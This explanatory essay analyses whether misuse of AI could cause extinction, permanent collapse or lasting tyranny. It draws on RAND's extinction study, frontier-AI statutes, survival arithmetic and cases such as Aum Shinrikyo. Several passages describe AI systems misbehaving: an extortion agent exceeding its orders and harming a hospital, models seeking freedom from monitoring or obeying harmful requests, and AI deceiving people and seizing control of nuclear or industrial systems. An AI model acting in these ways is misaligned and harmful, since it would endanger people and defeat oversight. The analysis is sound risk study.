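# Misuse of AI to cause existential-scale harm: current models and the effect of strong agency

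## What counts as existential-scale harm from misuse of AI?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause harm. It includes both faking a voice on the telephone and getting help with a biological weapon. Part of the debate about misuse concerns the worst outcomes, in which a person, group or state could use AI to kill everyone, destroy civilisation permanently, or take permanent power over the whole world. Philosophers have written about outcomes on that scale for decades. Legislators in California and New York have more recently written "catastrophic risk" from AI into law, but they use the term for far smaller harms.

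### Extinction, collapse and permanent loss of freedom

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) provides the usual starting point. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. This definition includes a future in which humanity lives on indefinitely at a level of development somewhat above today's but never advances further. Few people would call that a disaster, and no attacker is likely to aim for it. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives a shorter list that suits misuse better: a world without humans, a world that has permanently lost civilisation, and a world whose civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form. Existential-scale harm, in this sense, is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of freedom from which humanity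 never recovers.

A global catastrophe is harm on a world scale, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity can still recover. Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why the difference between a global and an existential catastrophe matters. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only killing everyone would also end all the history that might have followed, on a planet that should stay habitable for another billion years. With about 8 billion people alive today, the 99% war would leave some 80 million. It would be worse than anything in the historical record, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt.

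Bostrom thinks one might expect humanity to recover even from a complete collapse of global civilisation, and concludes that anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. Misuse scenarios need the same explanation. An attack that blacked out every power grid on Earth would be a catastrophe, but it would count as existential only if there were a reason why nobody would ever restore power.

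Loss of freedom is harder to place on a scale, since it need not kill many people. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the entire world, so that most people who live afterwards live badly. She argues that a definition based on extinction alone leaves out cases like this one, which worry analysts at least as much. She also notes that someone who lived through such a takeover could not know for certain that it would last, since the regime might fall in thirty years. In practice, people who call a harm existential are judging that recovery is very unlikely, and they can be wrong.

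Not everyone uses the term this way. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (GovInfo), which excludes a permanent world dictatorship. Such a dictatorship would presumably count as a "global catastrophic risk", a term the Act uses for events that significantly harm or set back human civilisation (quoted in Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Philosophers also disagree about how bad extinction would be. Greaves notes that some theories of population ethics, and views that put the relief of suffering far above the creation of happiness, do not clearly imply that it would be enormously bad. This dispute does not affect whether people could cause extinction with AI.

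### Misuse, misalignment and accident

AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. In an accident, the system simply fails, as when hospital software misplaces a decimal point in a dose. In misalignment, the system pursues an aim that its developers and users did not mean to give it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates the question of whether anyone intended the harm from the question of whether a human or an AI carried it out, which these labels tend to merge. The second question has a wide range of answers because AI systems can operate with different degrees of autonomy. Chin places chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks at the human end of this range, as harm that humans both intend and carry out.

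Misuse, misalignment and accident become harder to tell apart as AI systems act more on their own. Suppose an extortion gang uses an AI system to lock one company's files. The system works out that pressure on the company's customers would make payment more likely, so it locks their files too, including a hospital's. The gang's intent makes this misuse, but the system's departure from its orders also looks like misalignment, or like an accident if the gang worded the orders badly. A workable rule is to call a case misuse whenever a person set out to do serious harm with the system, and to ask separately how much of the resulting harm that person wanted. That question matters for existential risk because very few people may want everyone dead, while many more want limited violence, and a system that goes beyond their aims could in principle cause existential harm.

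SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, puts misuse and loss of control under a single definition of catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human supervision, commits a cyberattack or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The gang's runaway system could qualify on the last two grounds, since the gang is its user.

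The distinction between misuse and misalignment still matters to developers, because a remedy for misalignment can make misuse easier. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on three sets of written principles: one for a virtuous agent with its own projects, one for a subordinate agent that takes its goals from human authorities, and one for a generic helpful and harmless assistant. They tested how far each model endorsed or displayed traits that would be dangerous in a much more powerful system, such as a desire for power or for freedom from monitoring, and how readily it complied with harmful requests. The subordinate models showed the least of these traits but complied most with harmful requests, and the safety of an AI that always obeys depends on who gives the orders. The main runs used a small model, with replications on larger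 ones, and the harmful requests ranged from bullying to weapons, so the experiments show a conflict between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse but don't measure extinction risk.

### Uplift, agents and strong agency

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI, compared with their chance without it. To take a harmless example, if 40 in 100 people fill in a difficult tax form correctly with a search engine and the official guidance, and 55 in 100 do so when they also have a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is 15 percentage points. Because the baseline includes the search engine, a model that repeats what any library holds may give no uplift, even if its answers sound alarming. SB 53 makes a similar exception for information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from other sources. Uplift can also look large or small depending on how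 it is expressed. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 3 in 1,000 triples the chance of success, but 997 attempts in 1,000 still fail.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. If a user asks about a trip to Lisbon, a plain chatbot lists some flights, while an agent searches for flights, picks one, starts filling in the booking form, and books the next best flight if the seat is gone.

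Strong agency is the ability to complete a long, many-step project in the world with little human help, including getting resources and recovering from failure. Opening a café would be an everyday test. The system would have to find premises, raise the money, hire a builder, replace the builder if he quit, pass the inspection and open some months later, with only occasional checks by the owner. Booking a flight takes far less agency, but no sharp line divides the systems that can do that from those that can open a café. Uplift means helping a person do a task, whereas a person using a strong agent may contribute little beyond the goal and the money.

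### How far apart the scales are

SB 53 defines catastrophe as "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident to which the model materially contributes. People often summarize the threshold in frontier-AI laws as 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, which leaves out serious injuries. Under SB 53, an incident that killed no one could meet the definition if it seriously injured 51 people or destroyed enough property.

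New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as first enacted in December 2025, covered "critical harms", defined as death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment then replaced that text with California's. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same thresholds of "more than fifty people" and $1 billion, lists the same three kinds of conduct, and adds that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing, confirms the figures in the final law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

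Scholars of catastrophe use much higher thresholds than the statutes do. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in a 2008 book that Baum (2009) reviewed, set the minimum for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Chin defines catastrophic risk in terms of several million fatalities or severe disruption to the global social and political order. The table compares these figures with the statutes' figure of 50, counting every casualty as a death.

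| Scale | Harm to people | Multiple of the 50-person figure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | 1 |
| RAISE Act as first enacted | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | 2 |
| Catastrophic risk (Chin) | several million deaths | about 60,000, at 3 million deaths |
| Global catastrophe (Bostrom and Ćirković, in Baum) | roughly 10 million deaths | 200,000 |
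| Parfit's 99% war, at today's population | about 7.9 billion deaths | about 158 million |
| Human extinction | about 8 billion deaths | 160 million |

The low figures in the statutes make sense for laws that mainly oblige developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, because a legislature that wants early warning has good reason to ask for it well before millions are at risk. The figures don't suit any other purpose. They also leave out permanent loss of freedom almost entirely, because a seizure of power that caused few casualties and little damage would not reach either threshold.

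### Why evidence of catastrophic risk falls short

A finding that a model poses "catastrophic risk" may therefore mean that it could help someone injure a few dozen people. Extinction would affect about 160 million times as many people as the 50-person figure, and would probably require a different kind of attack, because one that works in a single building may have no way of reaching the next city, let alone every continent. Humanity could also recover from very large attacks. One that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive, with most of its farms, hospitals and governments, and with strong reasons to prevent a second attack.

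Evidence that a model cannot help cause smaller harms is mostly also evidence that it cannot help cause existential ones. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, so the chance of an existential outcome can never exceed the chance of a catastrophic one. If a model could not help anyone kill 50 people, it is hard to see how it could help anyone kill 8 billion. A bloodless takeover is the exception, since it could be existential without killing anyone. Evidence that a model can help cause smaller harms is a weaker guide to existential risk, because it suggests that an attacker could get further than before but leaves open how far.

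That gap is no proof of safety either. Bostrom makes a general point about analyses that find a disaster extremely unlikely: the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw may be much larger than the chance it reports. Suppose an assessment puts the risk of extinction from some attack at one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the assessment is badly wrong, and that if it is wrong the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

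0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The numbers are invented, and anyone can make a remote danger look large by choosing bigger ones. What the argument does establish is that "no known route to extinction" and "no route to extinction" are different findings.

### The chain from intent to unrecoverable harm

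For misuse of AI to end in existential-scale harm, five things have to happen.

1. Someone has the intent to do great harm.
2. That person or group gets the capability, with AI making up for what they lack in knowledge, skill or staff.
3. They carry out the attack, which means completing every practical step without giving up, failing or being caught.
4. Defences fail to contain it. Against a disease these are doctors and vaccines; against a seizure of power they are courts, soldiers who refuse orders, and crowds.
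5. The harm proves unrecoverable.

Chin's pathway for biological and similar attacks follows comparable steps, from a hazard (a capable model) to an event (the release of a weapon) to a consequence (mass injury and loss of life). The pathway can end there because it describes a catastrophe, but a claim of existential harm must also address whether humanity could recover.

The risk is roughly the number of people with the intent multiplied by the probabilities of the four remaining links, each conditional on the earlier links having held. Suppose that over some period 1,000 people have the intent, 1% of them get the capability, a tenth of those carry out an attack, defences fail against a tenth of the attacks, and a tenth of the uncontained attacks prove unrecoverable. The risk is then 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1%. If AI raised the share who get the capability from 1% to 10%,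 the risk would rise to nearly 10%, but only if the people it added could mount attacks as dangerous as the others'. If they could manage only small attacks, the last factor for them would be close to zero and the total would barely change. These inputs are again made up, but they show where a claim about existential misuse can fail and why measuring one link is not enough to determine the overall risk.

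One of Bostrom's arguments depends on the number of people who have access to destructive power. He argues that civilisation could not last if some technology gave immense destructive power to a great many individuals, with no effective defence and no way to deny them access, because in a large enough population somebody will use whatever power is available. He remarks that the atomic bomb might have been such a technology if it had not required fissile material that is rare and expensive to make. His conclusion depends on all of these conditions, including the absence of any effective defence. It also assumes a weapon capable of ending civilisation, which is the part that no trial of an AI model can measure directly.

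## Which attacks could kill everyone or end civilisation for good?

In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to describe how AI could kill every human being. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon), began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team then tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. They left aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether an attempt could succeed.

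The team chose nuclear war, disease and global warming, three threats often described as existential. For each, they worked out what an attacker would have to do and whether anyone would survive. They did not count the collapse of society, and this strict standard later drew the main criticism of the study. Although they treated the AI itself as the attacker, much of their analysis concerns how many people a weapon could kill, which does not depend on whether a person or a machine uses it.

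### Nuclear war

Vermeer's team supposed that an AI could launch all of the world's nuclear warheads, more than 12,000 held by nine countries, and still expected some people to survive. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland with radiation. Even if the attacker chose the places that would burn most, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that ended the dinosaurs.

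Hunger would probably kill more people than the explosions. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey by ÓhÉigeartaigh, describes how smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Xia and colleagues modelled the effects and estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues, also using models, expected less soot and milder effects. If 5 billion of today's 8 billion people died, the 3 billion survivors would still be about a million times the few thousand that Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species. The estimates could therefore be wrong by a wide margin without changing RAND's conclusion.

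Expert bodies disagree. In 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats to health and found "extinction potential" in two of them, nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI. An editorial in the journal said the likelihood of both was low. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission stressed that famine would reach every region, including those far from the fighting. That would still be compatible with RAND's finding, which requires only that some people somewhere continue to have food.

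The RAND researchers also considered how AI might cause a nuclear launch. A government might give AI models a role in its nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive commanders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might take control of nuclear systems without authority. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) notes that the researchers thought AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because of strict safeguards, and that this could change. They expect survivors because of the number of weapons and their effects, so that conclusion would hold even if the safeguards failed. It would be weaker if arsenals returned to their 1980s peak, when, as ÓhÉigeartaigh records, countries held over 70,000 warheads.

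### Disease and the arithmetic of survival

RAND's team did consider disease a plausible extinction threat, although they could not determine whether it was a likely one. With 8 billion people alive, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of them would leave

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

survivors. To bring that number down to 4,000, an attack would have to kill all but one person in every 2 million.

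| Share of humanity killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 62.5% (5 billion deaths, as in the gravest nuclear estimate above) | 3 billion |
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.99995% | 4,000 |

These percentages depend on how many people catch the disease and how many of them die. Suppose a disease infected 99% of humanity and killed 99.99% of those infected. About 792,000 infected people would survive, along with 80 million who never caught it. A deadlier disease would barely change the number of survivors, so the main obstacle for an attacker who wanted to kill everyone would be the people who never caught it.

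This is why isolated communities are the main obstacle. Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design pathogens with close to 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But in a pandemic that threatened the whole species, some communities would cut themselves off, and the attacker would then need another way to find and kill them.

A few thousand people living together in an isolated place might also recover more easily than a much larger number of scattered survivors. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of a million would have about 100 people left, most of them strangers and few of them able to run a waterworks. An island that closed its harbour in time would still have its families, farms and doctor.

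Isolation protects a community only if it learns of an outbreak in time to shut it out. A separate RAND study of how the United States could withstand biological attacks includes a scenario in which much of the population catches a disease before anyone looks ill. Isolation must also last as long as the danger does, which is hard for a place that imports its food.

No past epidemic has come close to killing everyone in the world. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, according to studies that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. RAND's resilience study says severe biological attacks may approach the worst plagues in history, which would be a global catastrophe. Estimates of the extinction risk differ greatly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Ord put the chance as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century, a figure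 that the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised as too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh does not think anyone can give a robust probability, and the wide gap between these estimates supports his view.

An attacker might also combine several kinds of attack. The RAND report points out that no single weapon would then have to be as close to perfect, and ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise thinks disease is more plausible as one contributor to extinction than as its only cause. But the attacker would have to succeed at several difficult projects instead of one. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls total extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats together.

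### Attacks that would leave no refuge

Distance helps against a disease that passes from person to person, but it offers little protection against a change to the whole planet. RAND's team concluded that ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move to cooler places, even as far as the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, the team considered this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its own hypothesis.

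The difficulty is the quantity needed, a few hundred million tonnes. That is less than the plastic the world makes in a year, but a secret programme making 10 million tonnes a year would need 30 years to produce 300 million. Throughout that time it would have to hide its factories, and also hide the effects on the atmosphere from the scientists who monitor it. The project would suit a large state better than a small group. Of the RAND scenarios, this one has the firmest physical case for extinction but the weakest connection with AI. Vermeer remarked that people don't need AI's help to destroy themselves, and the RAND report said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in this scenario.

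Mirror life may be another exception to the finding that some people would survive. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but known life builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In 2024, when no such organism existed, Adamala and other leading biologists called in *Science* for a halt to research aimed at making one. As ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises their warning, mirror bacteria would probably escape the predators of ordinary bacteria and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. They could then spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species.

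If the biologists are right, an isolated community would have much less protection from mirror bacteria than from an ordinary pandemic. It could turn away infected visitors, but bacteria living in soil and water might arrive without them, and the community's crops and livestock could die too. The warning is based on what biologists know about immunity and ecology, because nobody could safely test it by releasing such an organism. The biologists warn of harm on an unprecedented scale, but they have not calculated that everyone would die. Halting the research while no one knows how to make a mirror bacterium would keep it from every would-be attacker.

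### Four requirements

Vermeer's team used the three scenarios to identify four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. They concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

1. The AI would need the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would need control of the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or the plants that make chemicals.
3. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, while hiding its actions for long enough to succeed.
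4. It would need to continue after society collapsed, without people to maintain it.

The last requirement follows from the calculation about survivors. Killing the remaining isolated communities would take further action after the main attack, and by then the people who run power stations and data centres would be dying. According to The Sociable, the authors thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

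In a case of misuse, people could supply the objective and do some of the physical work. The Los Angeles Times notes that humans oversee and carry out the attack in the report's pathogen scenario. To meet the fourth requirement, these people would have to outlive most of their victims and keep working in a ruined world. How far strong agency develops will determine which of the requirements an AI agent could meet for them. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he does not think any of the three scenarios could happen by accident.

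### Does extinction have to come first?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It complained that RAND's researchers had given no reason why an AI far cleverer than them should limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. The complaint has some force, because three failed scenarios cannot prove that no scenario would work. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that technologies nobody has yet developed may well pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. However, the Observatory did not describe a fourth weapon, and one reader replied that a concrete example would have helped.

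The Observatory's main argument was that an attacker could take control of the world without killing most people. Conquerors seldom kill everybody in the territory they want. After German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Observatory wrote, the Netherlands surrendered, so the attacker gained control of a country of 9 million by killing about 0.01% of its population. An AI, or a group of people with an AI, that gained control of the world in this way could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time, so it might never need an attack that killed 99.99995% of humanity at once.

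Applied to 8 billion people, the Rotterdam ratio would give about a million deaths. That shows how much lower the bar for control might be, but the comparison is loose. The Dutch gave in to an army that was already in their country and could occupy the rest. Other countries fought on, and the occupation ended after five years. Controlling the world would require every state to submit, including those with nuclear weapons, and the control would have to last. The Observatory conceded that its scenario was speculative and that calculation could do little to settle it.

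The question in the title of the RAND study is about extinction, so whether anyone survives is the right test. That test is too strict for existential risk in general, which also includes a permanent loss of freedom. Citing the study as evidence against every kind of existential harm from AI therefore goes beyond what it was meant to show.

The result also depends on who is in control after an attack. The survivor arithmetic assumes that the people left alive are free to recover. If an enemy still ruled 800,000 survivors, their recovery would depend on what it allowed. The enemy would also have less need to hide its actions, since no human authority would be left to stop it. RAND's fourth requirement allows for an attacker that can continue after society collapses, but none of the three scenarios includes one that takes control first and kills later.

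When humans misuse AI, though, control is less likely to lead to extinction. Rulers who killed all their subjects would have nobody left to rule, and extinction would require the rulers to die eventually too. A group that had seized the world would more probably want to keep it, and the existential harm would then be its lasting hold on power. The Observatory's sequence is a more serious worry with an AI that has its own aims and doesn't need people.

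### Collapse without recovery

A collapse can kill far fewer people than extinction would and still be existential if nobody ever rebuilds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines civilisational collapse as a large and persistent loss of the organisational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that global civilisation needs. Societies might lose some of these capacities for centuries and then regain them. They could also recover without restoring today's countries or machines. For example, if survivors lost the ability to make microchips for 500 years but kept farming and writing, and their descendants later built a thriving society, the collapse would have been recoverable.

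*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of collapse and recovery, describes recovery by the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives the collapse (the recovery fraction) and the time that rebuilding takes (the recovery delay). People can improve both in advance, for instance by storing essential knowledge in "recovery kits". The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic, which holds over a million seed samples, does something similar for farming. The model helps to show what preparation could achieve, but it cannot predict what fraction would survive a particular attack.

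*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) gives reasons for pessimism about small groups of survivors. It mainly examines how an organised society could feed itself if farming failed everywhere, partly with food grown from microbes. If society collapsed too, survivors would struggle to maintain power plants or make the equipment they needed, and repairs would be harder still without power. Only a few places could support many people. This case is extreme because the survivors would have lost both agriculture and industry. Most pandemics or blackouts would leave the soil and seeds intact, and people farmed for thousands of years without electricity.

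RAND's researchers thought that the risk of eventual extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because so small a population would be much more vulnerable to natural catastrophes. They may overstate this risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, and for most of that record humans were few and had simple tools. At that rate, a small surviving population would face a risk of at most about 0.1% over 1,000 years and 1.1% over 10,000 years.

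The survivors of an attack could be worse off than early humans. They might number only a few thousand and live in a damaged environment, and people who had always bought their food would have to learn to produce it. Baum has cautioned that the estimate leaves out how natural threats interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

The epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas are a more troubling precedent. By one estimate, they killed 90% of the indigenous population. Indigenous peoples survived, but Europeans also conquered them, and states such as the Aztec and Inca empires never returned. Recovery may therefore be much harder for survivors who face a conqueror than the number of deaths would suggest. Bostrom expects that humanity would rebuild after a collapse, which looks reasonable if the attacker is gone and farming is still possible, but much less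 so if either condition fails. ÓhÉigeartaigh's survey gives no death toll beyond which recovery becomes impossible.

### Could a cyberattack end civilisation?

Lists of ways AI could destroy humanity often include cyberattacks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes an attack that cripples the world's infrastructure, but offers no evidence about how large such an attack could be. According to Common Dreams, the Lancet commission's examples of malicious use include ransomware (software that locks computers until the owner pays) aimed at health care and finance worldwide.

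The best reason to take the idea seriously is that cities depend on constant deliveries. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warns that global supply chains are fragile and that a disaster that interrupted power and food would quickly make cities uninhabitable. If an attack stopped electricity across several continents for months, people would die of thirst, hunger and untreated illness, possibly in enormous numbers. The attack could also leave governments unable to respond to a simultaneous pandemic or war.

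Permanent collapse would be harder to cause with a cyberattack, which can stop machines and sometimes damage them but leaves farmland and books intact. Engineers could disconnect the affected equipment, run some of it by hand and rebuild the rest. Countries use different systems, so the attacker would have to disable many of them and then keep defeating the repairs for generations to make the collapse last. Even if the blackout killed 90% of humanity, the remaining 800 million people would be about as many as lived on Earth in the mid-eighteenth century, and they would have far more tools and knowledge than people had then.

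A worldwide blackout would also eventually shut down the computers behind the attack, unless they had a power supply that could run without outside help, which is RAND's fourth requirement. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Los Angeles Times that doomsday arguments about AI in general "don't really hold water", and that the leading laboratories like them partly because they help with recruitment. His point about recruitment has no bearing on whether engineers could restore a power grid, but the practical obstacles support his scepticism about this route.

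On the evidence so far, a cyberattack alone could plausibly cause a global catastrophe, but nobody has convincingly explained how it would permanently prevent recovery. It could still be a step towards something worse. RAND researchers thought that an AI trying to take control of nuclear weapons would most likely work through computer systems, and a group seeking lasting power over other people might begin with the networks those people depend on.

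## Who would attempt it, and what has stopped them so far?

RAND's researchers left motive aside, but it greatly reduces the number of likely human attackers. Terrorism of any kind is rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that this is because most people don't want to commit it and are busy. Of those who turn to violence, very few want everyone dead, and those few have seldom managed to kill more than a handful of people.

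### Lone attackers, cults, terrorist organisations and states

| Attacker | Usual aims | Resources | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | Revenge, fame or a cause | One person's savings and skills | Often weeks or months, occasionally years |
| Apocalyptic group | To hasten or survive a foretold end of the world | Members' money and labour, sometimes trained scientists | Years |
| Terrorist organisation | Political change, territory, support | Hundreds or thousands of members and a regular income | Decades |
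| State | Security, and power over rivals | Laboratories, armies and taxes | Decades |

The attackers with the most resources usually have the most to lose, so the desire to cause unlimited harm is most common among those with the fewest resources. One exception was Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who had a doctorate in mathematics and wanted industrial civilisation to collapse. He killed three people in a bombing campaign that lasted 17 years.

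Skill does not imply a wish for mass death either. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. According to Transformer, this is still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, one of the few lone attackers with expert training chose a small number of targets.

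### Who wants everyone dead?

The philosopher Émile Torres has tried to list the kinds of "omnicidal" actors, people who would kill all of humanity if they could. In work that includes *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), Torres asks who would press a doomsday button if one existed, which separates what people want from what they are able to do. The candidates include religious believers who think the world must be destroyed before it can be saved, radical environmentalists who see humanity as a disease of the planet, and people who think ending all life would be a kindness because it would end suffering. They also include individuals with a private hatred of the species. One of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999, for example, wrote that no one should survive.

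People like this exist, and some have used AI. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's study of how Islamic State adopts technology, mentions that other extremists, including efilists, have also planned attacks with chatbots. Efilists believe that life involves so much suffering that it ought to end. In 2025 a man with similar views bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Although his beliefs in principle called for extinction, the attack killed only him and injured four others.

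Terrorist organisations have a reason to avoid starting an epidemic because they have supporters to keep. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out that even Islamic State would not want a disease to kill large numbers of its own followers. Most groups that attack civilians want a political or symbolic effect, and an epidemic is a poor way to get one because nobody can predict whom it will reach. Cults have no constituents to protect, and neither do what the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society and hope to bring it down through chaos. Byman and Subrahmanian see a bigger danger in these two groups.

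That label still covers more people than would pass Torres's test. Someone who wants society to collapse may expect to enjoy the aftermath, and many people who long for an apocalypse assume they will survive it. Nobody has a reliable count of how many people would press the button knowing it would kill them too.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Biosecurity experts cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, more often than any other case. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that Armageddon was near and that his followers would survive it and build a new society. In 1990 the cult ran 25 candidates for parliament, including Asahara, and all of them lost. It then put much of its effort into weapons. Aum wanted to kill an enormous number of people, but it expected its followers to survive, so even the standard example of an apocalyptic attacker did not clearly want extinction.

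Few private groups have had as many resources as Aum. It had thousands of followers, its own land and buildings, and wealth estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Byman and Subrahmanian note that it had many scientists and engineers. The Japanese police were slow to investigate it because it was a legally recognised religion.

Between 1990 and 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make and release biological weapons, and nobody is known to have died as a result. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for a 2011 study, traced the failure to several causes. Some of the material was harmless, and the attempts to release it also failed. The staff had scientific degrees but little practical experience. Shoko Asahara's absolute authority as leader got projects started and funded quickly, but it also distorted the cult's judgement of their progress. Because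 the work was secret, members could not ask an outside expert what they were doing wrong.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995, with a police raid approaching, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, and later counts add a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. Transformer's account suggests that a better-planned release might have killed hundreds or even thousands. The police arrested most of the leaders within months.

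A capable AI adviser might have noticed some of Aum's scientific mistakes. It would have helped less with a leader whom nobody dared to contradict, and it could not have given the staff years of laboratory practice. Aum's money, time and scientific degrees were not enough to cause a biological catastrophe, let alone extinction. But the group kept trying for five years despite repeated failures, in a country that was at peace and had a competent police force. A similar group with better advice could avoid Aum's errors.

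### Why a state might build a weapon it never means to use

States have the resources and patience that cults lack. Almost no government wants to end civilisation, but some have built weapons that might do so. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation so terrible that no one attacks first, and a government can sincerely hold to that policy while hoping never to act on it. In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme version, an imaginary "doomsday machine" that would destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He thought it would be a very effective deterrent, but that no sensible government should want one because a single error would kill everybody.

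Deterrence cannot explain every such programme, because a secret weapon deters nobody. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Its leaders suspected that the United States was cheating too, so one motive was fear of falling behind. A programme of that size also has managers who want to keep it and its budget going. In 1979 anthrax accidentally escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

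A state can therefore create the means of a global catastrophe without intending to cause one. The danger then comes from accident, theft, a false alarm or a leader who is losing a war. Governments are much more restrained when they deal with terrorists. Byman and Subrahmanian expect state sponsors to prefer limited, deniable attacks. A sponsor also has good reason not to give a group a capability that it could not control afterwards.

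### Ability and restraint

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that AI could remove one of the main protections against mass murder, which is that the motive and the ability to cause great destruction seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to start a plague probably has years of training, a disciplined character and a career to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill thousands but cannot acquire the skill without becoming a rather different person.

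AI might give a loner the necessary skill without years of training. Amodei, quoted in Transformer, fears that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He thinks there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. He adds that AI might also let experts do more damage than they could before.

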